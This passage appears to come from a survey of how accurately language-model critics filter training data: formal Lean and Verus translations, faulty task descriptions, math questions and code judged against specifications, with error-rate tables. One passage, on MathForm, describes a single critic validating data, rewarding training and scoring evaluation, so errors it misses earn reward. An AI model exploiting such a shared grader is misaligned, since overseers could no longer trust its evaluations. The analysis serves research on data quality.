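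Later work used more labels and newer critics. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-122B on 1,487 labelled translations, most of them textbook exercises. The published totals imply a false acceptance rate of 12.8% and a false rejection rate of 19.7%. Keeping only the accepted translations would raise purity (the share that are faithful) from 38.9% to 80.0%. The critic did much worse on 143 statements from more advanced mathematics, where 38 of the 78 it rejected were faithful.

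Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping a translation only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An expert agreed with 67 of a sample of 70 acceptances. Three reviewers who did not know the critics' verdicts judged 13 of the 67 rejected translations correct. When the sample is scaled up to all 131 accepted translations, these results imply that the critics accepted about 9% of incorrect translations and rejected about 9% of correct ones. Adding Gemini changed few decisions, since it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all systems.

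On 59 translations from another system, the same rule accepted 2 of the 12 unfaithful ones and rejected 3 of the 47 faithful ones. LeanScorer, an earlier critic based on DeepSeek-V3, accepted 3 of the 12 and rejected 11 of the 47. Six of the 12 unfaithful translations did not compile, so both critics had to catch only the other six.

The next table compares these results with those for Verus. The odds multiplier allows comparison between sets with different base rates, but it does not adjust for difficulty.

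| Measured by | Critic | Items | False acceptance | False rejection | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | 527 Verus specifications | 25.7% | 7.7% | 3.6 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 500 Lean statements | 17.2% | 4.4% | 5.6 |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | 1,487 Lean statements | 12.8% | 19.7% | 6.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 198 Lean statements | about 9% | about 9% | about 10 |

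### When the translator is better than the critic

A critic can become a poor filter as translations improve, even if its accuracy doesn't drop, because a smaller share of the translations it rejects are wrong. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 of the translations that compiled, about one in eight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections with access to Lean and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed the other 50 to mistakes by the critic, defects in the textbook statements, or both.

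The base rate of flawed translations explains much of this. Suppose a critic rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of flawed ones. If 30% of the translations are flawed, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are flawed, that falls to 8%, so most of the data the filter discards is good.

The review missed about one error in six on translations that people had already labelled, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly judging its own work. However, Lean proofs independently showed that GPT-5.2 had graded equivalent translations differently in nine pairs. The study does not measure how many flawed translations GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so the share of kept translations that are correct is unknown.

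A developer may not notice such problems if the same critic also scores the final result. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same prompt to validate training data, reward the translation model during training and evaluate it afterwards. If the critic misses a kind of error, translations with that error can enter the data, earn a reward and count as correct in the evaluation.

### Back-translation

Some filters translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *FMC* (2025), a collection of competition problems in Lean, uses DeepSeek-R1 for this. The reasoning is that models are better at explaining Lean than at writing it, and that comparing two informal texts is fairly simple.

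The model that translates back should not see the original, because it might copy the original's meaning instead of translating the Lean code. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) follows this rule, then asks a critic whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. The statement scores 3 if both hold, 2 if only the first holds, and normally 1 if the first fails. A score of 2 means the Lean statement is stronger than the original, which the scoring guide treats as acceptable. Accepting a stronger statement makes sense when it already has a proof, since that proof also establishes the original theorem. But if the statement is an unproved training task, the stronger version may be false.

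*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also has a model turn the back-translation into a formal statement again. A formal check then tests whether the two formal statements are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation step changed the meaning, and a critic examines all the versions to find which step did. If they are equivalent, the first translation may still be wrong, because a later step can repeat or cancel its error.

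Developers also use back-translation for program specifications. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes Claimcheck, which translates verified Dafny lemmas back into ordinary language to find mismatches with their intended meaning. The paper also warns that a back-translation that matches the original is not always reliable evidence that the first translation was correct.

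### Which errors critics catch and which they miss

The easiest errors to catch are visible in the formal text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, many of the bad translations from older systems contained the placeholder "True" or assumptions that no object could satisfy. A critic can also find many omissions by checking whether each part of the informal text has a formal counterpart, such as the missing smallest ratio in the rectangle problem. *FormaTheoria* (2026) gives its reviewing model a checklist of common errors, including moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions.

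A model can also mistranslate a false claim by turning it into a true one, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction". A critic that judges whether the formal statement is sensible, without comparing it closely with the source, has no basis for rejecting it.

Errors are harder to spot when every part of the original has a counterpart but one counterpart means something different. In the Codeforces problem, for example, the parity condition replaces the common-divisor condition. In Lean, this often happens because familiar symbols follow unfamiliar conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. Some critic prompts now include warnings about such conventions, such as the reminder in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) that Lean's natural numbers include zero.

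In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the original theorem says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation repeats this almost word for word, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the translation 10 out of 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. Back-translation could easily miss the error too, because a model would naturally translate the Lean symbol as "inverse" and reproduce the original sentence.

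A computer can find some of these errors by searching for a counterexample. Che and colleagues ran such a search on 1,527 translations, along with a check for contradictory assumptions. The two methods flagged 47 translations, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful, but those 45 were only about 5% of all the unfaithful translations. Most of the others were true, consistent statements about the wrong thing, so there was no counterexample or contradiction to find. Adding the evidence from these checks to Qwen3.5-122B's prompt did not improve its accuracy, which was 84.5% without the evidence and 84.0% with it.

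The two flagged translations that had been labeled faithful were false when n = 0. Other studies also found mistakes in their labels. Zhang and colleagues report two errors, confirmed by Lean, that most of their human reviewers had missed. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026), a critic decided whether existing Lean theorems matched informal ones. A manual review found that 14 of the 16 matches it appeared to have wrongly accepted were correct.

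These mistakes make it hard to compare critics across the two fields. A hidden test can expose the parity error even if a reader would miss it, so errors of that kind count towards GPT-5.3-Codex's false acceptance rate of 25.7%. Expert labels for Lean translations include only the errors that people noticed, and the matrix example shows that people and critics can overlook the same error. The false acceptance rates in mathematics may therefore be lower partly because the labels miss more errors.

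## How accurately critics find faults in problems written in ordinary language

A critic that checks a Lean or Verus translation can compare it with the informal text it was translated from. When the candidate item is itself an informal text, such as a programming exercise or a mathematics question, the critic usually has nothing to compare it with and must judge from the wording alone whether the task has a definite answer and whether any answer supplied with it is right.

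### Five kinds of fault

Researchers classify faults in different ways, but most of what they look for falls into five groups.

- Ambiguity: Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, quote the task "Find the peak element in the given array", which could mean the largest value or any value larger than its neighbours.
- Missing information: Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, describe a question that asks for the sum of a polygon's interior angles without giving the number of sides.
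- Contradiction: a task in *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) asks for the n smallest items in a dataset but tells the programmer to return only one.
- Impossible premise: a geometry question gives a shape a negative area, in another example from Shen and colleagues.
- Wrong reference answer: Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found a task that names one data file while its reference solution reads another, so the stored answer belongs to a different question.

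The groups overlap. Akli and colleagues class the peak-element task as missing information, because one more sentence would make its meaning clear. If a clear question has a wrong reference answer, a critic can find the fault only by solving the question or comparing the answer with something else.

### Programming tasks with deliberate faults

To measure error rates, researchers need tasks whose faults they already know. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Five researchers reviewed the results, judged that 93% contained the intended fault, and corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then classified 300 original and 300 rewritten tasks as clear or unclear.

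None of the models did this well. Larbi and colleagues score them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The best scores were 0.47 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP, and the worst were slightly below zero. A model that scored 0.47 and made both kinds of error equally often would accept about a quarter of the flawed tasks and reject about a quarter of the sound ones. Most models found contradictions easiest to identify and ambiguities hardest. The models' explanations were almost always unclear or irrelevant, so a developer would rarely learn what to repair, even from a correct rejection.

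Some of the labels are doubtful, though. One original task asks for a function that swaps the case of each letter. The version labelled contradictory asks for lowercase letters to become capitals and existing capitals to stay as they are. This changes the task but doesn't make it contradictory, so a critic that called it clear would be right.

Models wrote correct code much less often when the problem descriptions contained faults. GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original HumanEval tasks, 45.1% of the incomplete versions, 34.8% of the ambiguous ones and 6.7% of the contradictory ones. The tests still checked for the original behaviour, so the last figure is low partly because of tasks whose descriptions now specified something else.

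### SpecValidator

Akli and colleagues trained a small critic, SpecValidator, to find faults in problem descriptions. They had GPT-5-mini alter descriptions from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, by replacing precise words with vague ones, removing one constraint, or adding typing and formatting errors. This gave 6,573 faulty descriptions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B to sort descriptions into four classes, one for each kind of fault and one for clean text.

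SpecValidator classified 81% of the test descriptions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 51% correctly, or 55% when its prompt included four labelled examples, and GPT-5-mini about 46% with or without the examples. SpecValidator's most common error was to confuse clean descriptions with those that lacked a constraint. A missing constraint is harder to see than a vague word or a typing error because the remaining text reads normally.

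The comparison probably favours SpecValidator, which was trained on the same kind of edits that it was tested on. Akli and colleagues also do not mention keeping all versions of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they did not, SpecValidator could have been trained on the complete version of a task and used it to detect what was missing from the altered one, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini were given only the description.

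A task description can remain clear after a constraint is deleted if its examples supply the missing information. One altered HumanEval task asks for a number to be inserted "into" a list, where the original said between every two consecutive elements, but its example still shows [1, 2, 3] becoming [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. Deleting a constraint changed most models' success rates by no more than two percentage points on LiveCodeBench, where problems come with such examples, but lowered success by 7.9 to 15.3 points on HumanEval. A filter that rejected every description with a missing constraint would therefore discard many tasks that a model could still learn from.

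Akli and colleagues also ran SpecValidator on 456 original descriptions, all nominally clean. It flagged 83 of them, with 33 from MBPP, 50 from LiveCodeBench and none from HumanEval. Three researchers read the 33 from MBPP and agreed that 24 were under-specified, including "Filter a dictionary based on values", which gives no condition to filter by. The other nine were false rejections, at least 5.2% of the sound MBPP descriptions in the sample. The false acceptance rate on real faults is unknown because nobody reviewed the descriptions that SpecValidator passed.

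The LiveCodeBench descriptions were too long to inspect, so Akli and colleagues treat models' frequent failures on the flagged tasks as evidence that the descriptions are faulty. But the average failure rate across the study's ten models was 76% both on the flagged tasks and on LiveCodeBench as a whole. On MBPP, it was 61% on the flagged tasks and 54% overall. The human review is therefore the only good evidence that SpecValidator finds real faults, and it covers 33 descriptions.

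### Five checks for mathematics questions

MathQ-Verify, a procedure by Shen and colleagues, splits the critic's judgment into five checks and keeps a question only if it passes all of them.

1. The text must be a genuine mathematics question, without leftover instructions such as "please rewrite" and without the answer.
2. The text must be free of spelling, grammar and formatting errors.
3. Each condition, taken separately, must obey the rules of its field. A negative area fails here.
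4. The conditions must be compatible with one another. A question fails if it says that x is even and also that x = 2k + 1 for a whole number k.
5. The conditions must be sufficient to derive what the question asks for. The polygon without a number of sides fails here.

Before the third check, the critic breaks the question into its smallest conditions and its goals, so that it can examine them individually.

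Shen and colleagues tested the procedure on ValiMath, a benchmark of 1,299 sound questions and 848 flawed ones. To build it, they had five models write 10,000 questions based on an existing collection, and eight trained experts labelled a selection. The table compares MathQ-Verify with a prompt that only asks whether the question is correct. The error rates are calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

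| Critic | False acceptance, one prompt | False rejection, one prompt | False acceptance, five checks | False rejection, five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 10% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 30% | 38% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 24% | 31% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 27% | 20% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 31% | 16% | 31% |

The five checks helped every model overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 accepted fewer flawed questions, while o4-mini and GPT-4o rejected fewer sound ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest odds multiplier, at 4.3, up from 2.3 with the single prompt. The critics of Lean statements in the previous section had multipliers from 5.6 to about 10, but most of those critics were newer, and the items differ too much for a strict comparison.

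When five models all had to accept a question, false acceptance fell to 6.4% and purity reached 92.4%, but the filter discarded 49.2% of the sound questions. All five models still accepted 54 flawed questions.

Shen and colleagues also removed one check at a time from the procedure with o4-mini as the critic. Their results imply that the language check eliminated about 120 flawed questions that the other checks missed, along with about five sound ones. The contradiction check eliminated about 41 flawed and 24 sound questions. The check for missing information was the least accurate, eliminating about 33 flawed and 37 sound questions. These counts are uncertain by several questions because the critic's answers vary between runs, but the ranking of the checks is clear. Unfortunately, the critic was most accurate on language errors, and spelling and formatting errors do little harm. In experiments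 by Akli and colleagues, they lowered success on programming tasks by less than four percentage points, while missing constraints did the most damage.

The way ValiMath was built also suggests that rejections can be unreliable. Fewer than 30% of the raw questions were flawed, so Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to select a set for expert review that was intended to be three-quarters flawed. The experts found flaws in only 39.5% of the questions in the final benchmark.

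### What the statistics and the model each contribute

Models' answers to a question can also show that the question is faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collects many models' answers to every question in a benchmark and marks each one right or wrong. If the benchmark measures a single ability, a model with a high total score should be more likely than a weaker model to get any particular question right. A wrong reference answer can reverse this pattern, because the strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong.

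One method uses three statistics to find suspicious questions. The first is a question's average correlation with the other questions, the second adjusts those associations for the variation expected by chance, and the third is the correlation between success on the question and the total score. All three should be positive or zero, so a negative value is suspicious. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% were faulty.

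That figure measures the statistics without a language-model critic, and experts made the final decision. It is also the best result among the nine benchmarks and covers only the top of the list. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 88 known invalid questions out of 997, the statistics found many faults early and fewer later, and each missed some. A sound question can also look suspicious if it requires a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't. A more basic limitation for newly written training tasks is that the method needs reference answers and attempts by many models. If every model fails a question, there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation.

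Truong and colleagues tested a critic separately. According to Stanford AI Lab, the critic receives the question, the official answer and several models' responses, then classifies the question as valid or invalid and gives a short reason for an expert to check. OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions this way, and was correct on 98% of those it classified as invalid.

People found about 30 invalid questions in this sample. About 93% of the faults were grading errors, such as a scorer that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". Of the remaining questions, roughly one was ambiguous and one had a wrong reference answer. The test therefore shows that o1 can recognise two forms of the same answer, but it provides almost no evidence about whether o1 can find faults in the questions themselves. The lab does not report how many invalid questions o1 missed.

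### Question-answer pairs

The filter in *DKL* keeps only question-answer pairs that Llama 3.1 70B gives full marks (three points each for accuracy and usefulness, and two each for relevance and clarity). The researchers used it to clean their test questions, which were about two technical manuals.

In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers found 24 ill-formed, meaning that the question or answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without its original context. The filter removed 17 of these 24 (71%). One rejected answer listed a program's memory and processor use as "Not specified". Another referred the reader to "Section 10" of a file.

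The researchers do not report how many sound pairs the filter removed, but their other figures allow an estimate. For the first manual, the reviewers found 18% of the sampled pairs ill-formed, and the filter removed 26% of the full set. If the filter caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs, those would make up about 13% of the set, so the other 13% or 14% it removed must have been sound, which is about 17% of all the sound pairs. For the second manual, the reviewers found 30% ill-formed and the filter removed 32%, so the same calculation gives about 15%.

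At these rates, filtering would raise the share of sound pairs from 82% to about 93% for the first manual and from 70% to about 87% for the second. But about half of the pairs removed from the first set and a third of those removed from the second would be sound. The estimates are rough, because a result of 17 out of 24 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The prompt also asks the critic to rate factual accuracy without showing it the manual, so its ratings depend on what it learned in training.

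### Comparing the parts of a task

Critics can find faults more easily when an item contains several parts that should agree. Tu and colleagues give their critics the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring program and the computing environment together. In one scientific task, the instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring program searched for the drug's ordinary name. Each part looks reasonable on its own, and the task had passed several rounds of human review.

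The critics found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. A more independent test used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 faults. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, together found 20 of the 24 for less than $15 in total.

A fault counted as found if any of the five models reported it, so a single model would probably find fewer. The researchers did not check whether the models' additional reports were correct, so the false rejection rate is unknown. A developer who discarded every task with a reported fault might lose many good tasks.

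Tu and colleagues suggest that such faults arise because a benchmark's creator already has a solution in mind and forgets that others can't see the choices it contains. The reference solution records those choices, so a critic that has it can check whether the instructions leave any out. Without it, the critic has to come up with other possible meanings of the instructions itself.

### Why missing information is hard to judge

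A common explanation for these errors is that a capable model overlooks a gap because it fills it in with the most likely meaning, but when asked to be strict, it reports gaps that no sensible reader would worry about. The studies support the claim about strictness better than the claim about filling in gaps.

Models do fill in missing details. After Akli and colleagues removed a constraint from each HumanEval task, Claude Sonnet 4 still solved 86.0% of the tasks and GPT-5-mini 86.6%. Removing the word "ascending" from an MBPP instruction to sort a matrix has little effect, because most people would assume ascending order. Sometimes the assumption is wrong. When Larbi and colleagues removed the word "triangular" from a task about the volume of a prism, the model assumed that the user would supply the area of the base.

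But neither study checked whether a model overlooks the same gaps that it fills successfully. HumanEval and MBPP are old and widely published, so a model may have remembered the original task. A gap could also be hard to detect simply because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. SpecValidator had the same difficulty, even though it classifies descriptions without trying to solve the problems.

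In the study by Shen and colleagues, the models that reason at length accepted far fewer flawed questions than Qwen2.5-72B did, but they rejected more of the sound ones. The mathematics results don't suggest that more capable models miss more faults.

The tendency to invent gaps is clearest in the fifth check. When Shen and colleagues asked critics whether each ValiMath question was missing information, DeepSeek-R1 was right only 51.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 80.5%. A critic that never reported missing information would have scored 94.6%, because the experts recorded this fault in only 115 of the 2,147 questions. The experts noted only the first fault in each question, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real gaps in questions with an earlier error. Even so, the scores are consistent with the earlier result that this check removed more sound questions than flawed ones.

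Some filters have the critic solve the problem instead of asking for its opinion. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a value in an existing mathematics problem and rewrites the problem to ask for it, so the correct answer is known in advance. The critic must either answer the problem or report a fault, which can be that the problem has no unique answer or that it reveals the hidden value. A program then keeps the problem only if the critic's answer matches the hidden value. The filter still removes a sound problem if the critic invents an objection or makes a mistake in solving a hard one. It can also keep an ambiguous problem if the critic happens to guess the intended meaning.

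## How accurately critics judge code and reasoning against a specification

If the task is sound, a critic only has to judge whether a program or a chain of reasoning meets it. Researchers have found that critics often reject correct work and accept wrong work, even though this job seems easier than finding faults in a task because the critic has two texts to compare. In one study, several critics rejected more than half of the correct programs they read on one benchmark. In another, the best critic accepted half of the wrong Java functions.

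### Correct and buggy versions of the same program

Jin and Chen reported in February 2026 how five models judged programs for more than 700 Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, which is a set of 40 algorithms with known defects. They paired each task description with the benchmark's reference solution, which served as the correct program, and with a buggy program. Their results therefore show how often the models rejected correct programs and accepted buggy ones for the same tasks. The buggy programs for HumanEval and MBPP are altered versions of the reference solutions.

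The critic read one description and one program at a time and could not run code. The plain prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second prompt also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the error rates on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks.

| Critic | False acceptance, plain prompt | False rejection, plain prompt | False acceptance, full prompt | False rejection, full prompt |
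|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 35.9% | about 0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 34.7% | 7.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 58.5% | 5.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 74.7% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5.3% | 60.9% | 4.3% | 74.3% |

All five critics were far more likely to reject a correct program than to accept a buggy one, so as filters they would mostly err by discarding good data. If half of the candidates were correct, 86% of the programs accepted by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the plain prompt would be correct, but it would keep only 41.5% of the correct programs. GPT-4o, an older model, would do better on both measures, with 95% of accepted programs correct and 64% of correct programs kept.

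On HumanEval, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. That 2.4% is only four programs, so differences between critics at this level mean little. QuixBugs has even fewer programs, but some critics missed its bugs more often. With the plain prompt, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 22.5%.

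### How the prompt changes strictness

The full prompt raised every critic's false rejection rate on every benchmark compared with the plain prompt. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. On MBPP, it raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 35.9% to 74.1%, but lowered Mistral Small 3.1's from 60.9% to 47.8% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 58.5% to 55.7%.

Requiring GPT-4o to explain its answer removed more buggy programs but also many more correct ones. With the plain prompt, it kept 329 correct MBPP programs and 19 buggy ones. When it had to explain its answer, it kept about 133 correct programs and no buggy ones. A developer who switched to the stricter prompt would therefore lose about ten correct programs for each additional buggy one removed.

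Jin and Chen describe this result as contrary to the common belief that explanatory steps improve a model's reasoning. But they prompt the model to give its verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to inform it. The request itself may change the verdict, because asking for a correction suggests there is an error.

An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested two prompts that ask for analysis before the verdict and do not ask for a correction. The first tells the critic to list what the description requires and check the program against each item. The second tells it to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's false rejections fell from 47.6% to 14.6% on HumanEval and from 37.5% to 10.0% on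 QuixBugs.

The prompts didn't help in every case. The list prompt raised GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%, and the comparison prompt made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly worse on the same benchmark. A larger limitation is that this version of the study used only correct programs. A critic that answered yes to everything would have had a perfect score, so the results don't show whether the prompts made critics better or just more lenient.

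The exact rates are also uncertain, so the size of the full prompt's effect is less well established than its direction. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 version and 26.2% in the 2026 version. The 2026 paper gives two sets of results for the full prompt, which differ by as much as 12.5 percentage points. Small changes in wording or updates to the models behind the companies' interfaces could cause such differences, and Jin and Chen list both as risks.

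### Why critics reject correct programs

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by main objection. The most common objection (48.2%) was that the program's logic was wrong or a step was missing, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% of the objections relied on a requirement that was not in the description, 13.2% were about a supposed error at a boundary, such as using "less than" where "at most" was needed, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

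All five critics raised the same four objections most often. These objections are claims about what the program does, so a computer could in principle check them. Jin and Chen propose running the critic's corrected program alongside the original before accepting a rejection.

The count assumes that the rejected programs were correct, which depends on treating the benchmark's reference solution as the only standard. Some MBPP descriptions are too vague to determine which programs are correct. Akli and colleagues' reviewers judged one such description, a request to filter a dictionary, to be under-specified. A program that keeps every value of at least n is one reasonable answer, but a critic could fairly object that the description doesn't require it. Jin and Chen would count that objection as an added requirement or a misreading, though they acknowledge that a reference solution may be only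 one of several valid interpretations.

The results partly fit this explanation. With the plain prompt, all five critics rejected more reference solutions on MBPP than on HumanEval, and SpecValidator flagged original descriptions in MBPP but not in HumanEval. Some of these rejections would even be useful in a data filter, since a program is a poor training example if its description doesn't fully specify what it should do.

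But vague descriptions can't account for all the false rejections. GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many MBPP programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation, although the programs and descriptions were the same. Nobody has reviewed the 4,190 rejections to find out how many were reasonable.

### Critics that accept wrong programs

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, July 2025) found the opposite problem. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions that often depend on other code in a project or on outside libraries.

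The researchers used the benchmark's tests to decide which functions were correct. They first removed 59 problems whose reference solution failed the tests and 27 whose tests accepted an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value. This left 184 Java and 190 Python problems.

GPT-4-turbo, the best critic overall, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. These rates give odds multipliers of only 1.4 for Java and 1.3 for Python, so filtering a set in which half the functions were correct would raise its purity to 59% for Java and 57% for Python. The smallest critic, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished correct Java functions from wrong ones, accepting 82% of the correct ones and 79% of the wrong ones.

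Crupi and colleagues compared four prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer and one that asked for no explanation. The choice of prompt had little effect on how well each model's verdicts agreed with the tests. This is consistent with the large shifts Jin and Chen found, because a prompt can reduce one kind of error and increase the other while overall agreement stays about the same.

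The researchers read a random sample of mistakes from all eight models. In 37% of the false acceptances, the critic overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly required. In 32%, it failed to identify a particular piece of code from the surrounding project that the function needed. Another 27% resulted from ambiguous requirements, which were not really the critic's fault. The most common cause of false rejections (33%) was that the critic criticised statements that did not appear in the code, or reported that a requirement was missing when the function met it.

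Other work from 2025 called the tendency to approve too readily "agreeableness bias". But which error a critic makes more often depends on what it is judging as well as on the model. GPT-4-turbo was more likely to accept a wrong function than to reject a correct one in Java, and the reverse was true in Python.

### What moves a critic from one error to the other

One important difference between the two studies is where the bugs came from. Crupi and colleagues tested whether this matters, using 332 functions that passed their tests and that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. A program made a small random change to each function, of a kind that usually introduces a bug. Both critics then rejected at least 88% of the changed functions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. It had rejected only 65% of the Python functions that were wrong because their authors had made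 a mistake.

Most bugs in Jin and Chen's study were made by altering correct programs. Such bugs are probably easier to detect because they clash with the rest of the code. A model that misunderstands a description can write a wrong function in which every line fits with the others. Training data written by models contains mistakes like this, so a real filter would probably accept wrong code more often than the study's low false acceptance rates suggest.

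The 97% also overstates how well GPT-4-turbo recognised the bugs. The researchers made harmless changes to the same functions, such as renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 36% of these equivalent Python functions and 21% of the Java ones, although it had accepted the originals. It may therefore have rejected some of the buggy versions for reasons unrelated to the bug.

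GPT-4-turbo was also more likely to reject correct code if a person had written it. It rejected 47% of the human-written reference solutions to the Java problems, all of which passed their tests. The published averages imply that it rejected only about a fifth of the correct functions written by models. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. They found little sign that critics favour their own code. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own functions compared with those of other models, but by a negligible amount, and the other reliable critics showed no such bias.

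Jin and Chen use only human-written reference solutions as correct programs, so their false rejection rates may overstate how often a critic would reject correct model-written code. If so, the human solutions and the inserted bugs in their test set both make critics look stricter than they would be in use.

Missing context seems to matter less than the manual review might suggest. Crupi and colleagues reached the same conclusions about the critics' performance when they repeated the analysis on only the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that needed no outside code.

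The share of flawed candidates determines which kind of mistake a developer will notice, even when the critic's error rates stay the same. The table applies Claude 4.5 Sonnet's error rates on MBPP, using the plain prompt, to 1,000 candidates.

| Correct candidates | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs kept | Buggy programs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | about 527 | about 93 | about 373 | about 7 |
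| 100 | about 59 | about 841 | about 41 | about 59 |

The critic seems far too strict when the candidate programs are mostly good, because 85% of those it rejects are correct, but too lenient when they are mostly poor, because more than half of those it keeps are buggy.

A reviewer who expects many errors may also become stricter. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical questions, most of which the model had answered incorrectly. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had got only 20% right. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while agreement among a pool of other doctors did not change. Prompts that ask a critic to find and repair bugs may create a similar expectation, although neither study tested this in models.

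### Whether a correct rejection names the real error

A filter that only keeps or discards items needs the right verdict, even if the reason is wrong. The reason matters when a developer wants to repair a rejected item or know whether the critic would catch similar errors. A critic that rejects most programs will reject many buggy ones without finding the bugs.

Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check the explanations given with correct rejections under the full prompt. GPT-4o compared each explanation with the recorded type of bug, such as a wrong value, a wrong operator or a missing step.

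| Critic | Right type, HumanEval | Right type, MBPP | Right type, QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% |

The explanations matched the recorded symptom much more often, in at least 91% of cases. But the symptoms are broad categories such as "incorrect output", which fit almost any buggy program, so a match is weak evidence that the critic understood the fault.

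The scores for bug type have the opposite weakness, because an explanation can point to the right line and still count as a mismatch. In an example from the paper, a function should count the digits of a number by removing them until the number reaches 0, but its loop stops at 12. The critic identified the wrong stopping condition and gave the correct one. Its explanation still counted as a mismatch, because the critic labeled the fault as missing logic and the benchmark's label was a wrong value.

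In that example, the critic found the faulty line but misdescribed its effect on one input, which is a different mistake from the one the label records. The critic's account correctly implies that for 12345, the loop reaches 12 after removing three digits and returns 3 instead of 5. The critic then claimed that 11223305 causes the same early stop. But if the loop removes one digit at a time, that number never becomes 12, so the function would run forever.

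Some explanations also contradict the verdict. GPT-4o, acting as the checker, found 61 contradictions in its own output, and in 93% of them it rejected a program it described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147, and in 88% of those it accepted a program while describing a defect in it, so a script that reads only the verdict would keep the program.

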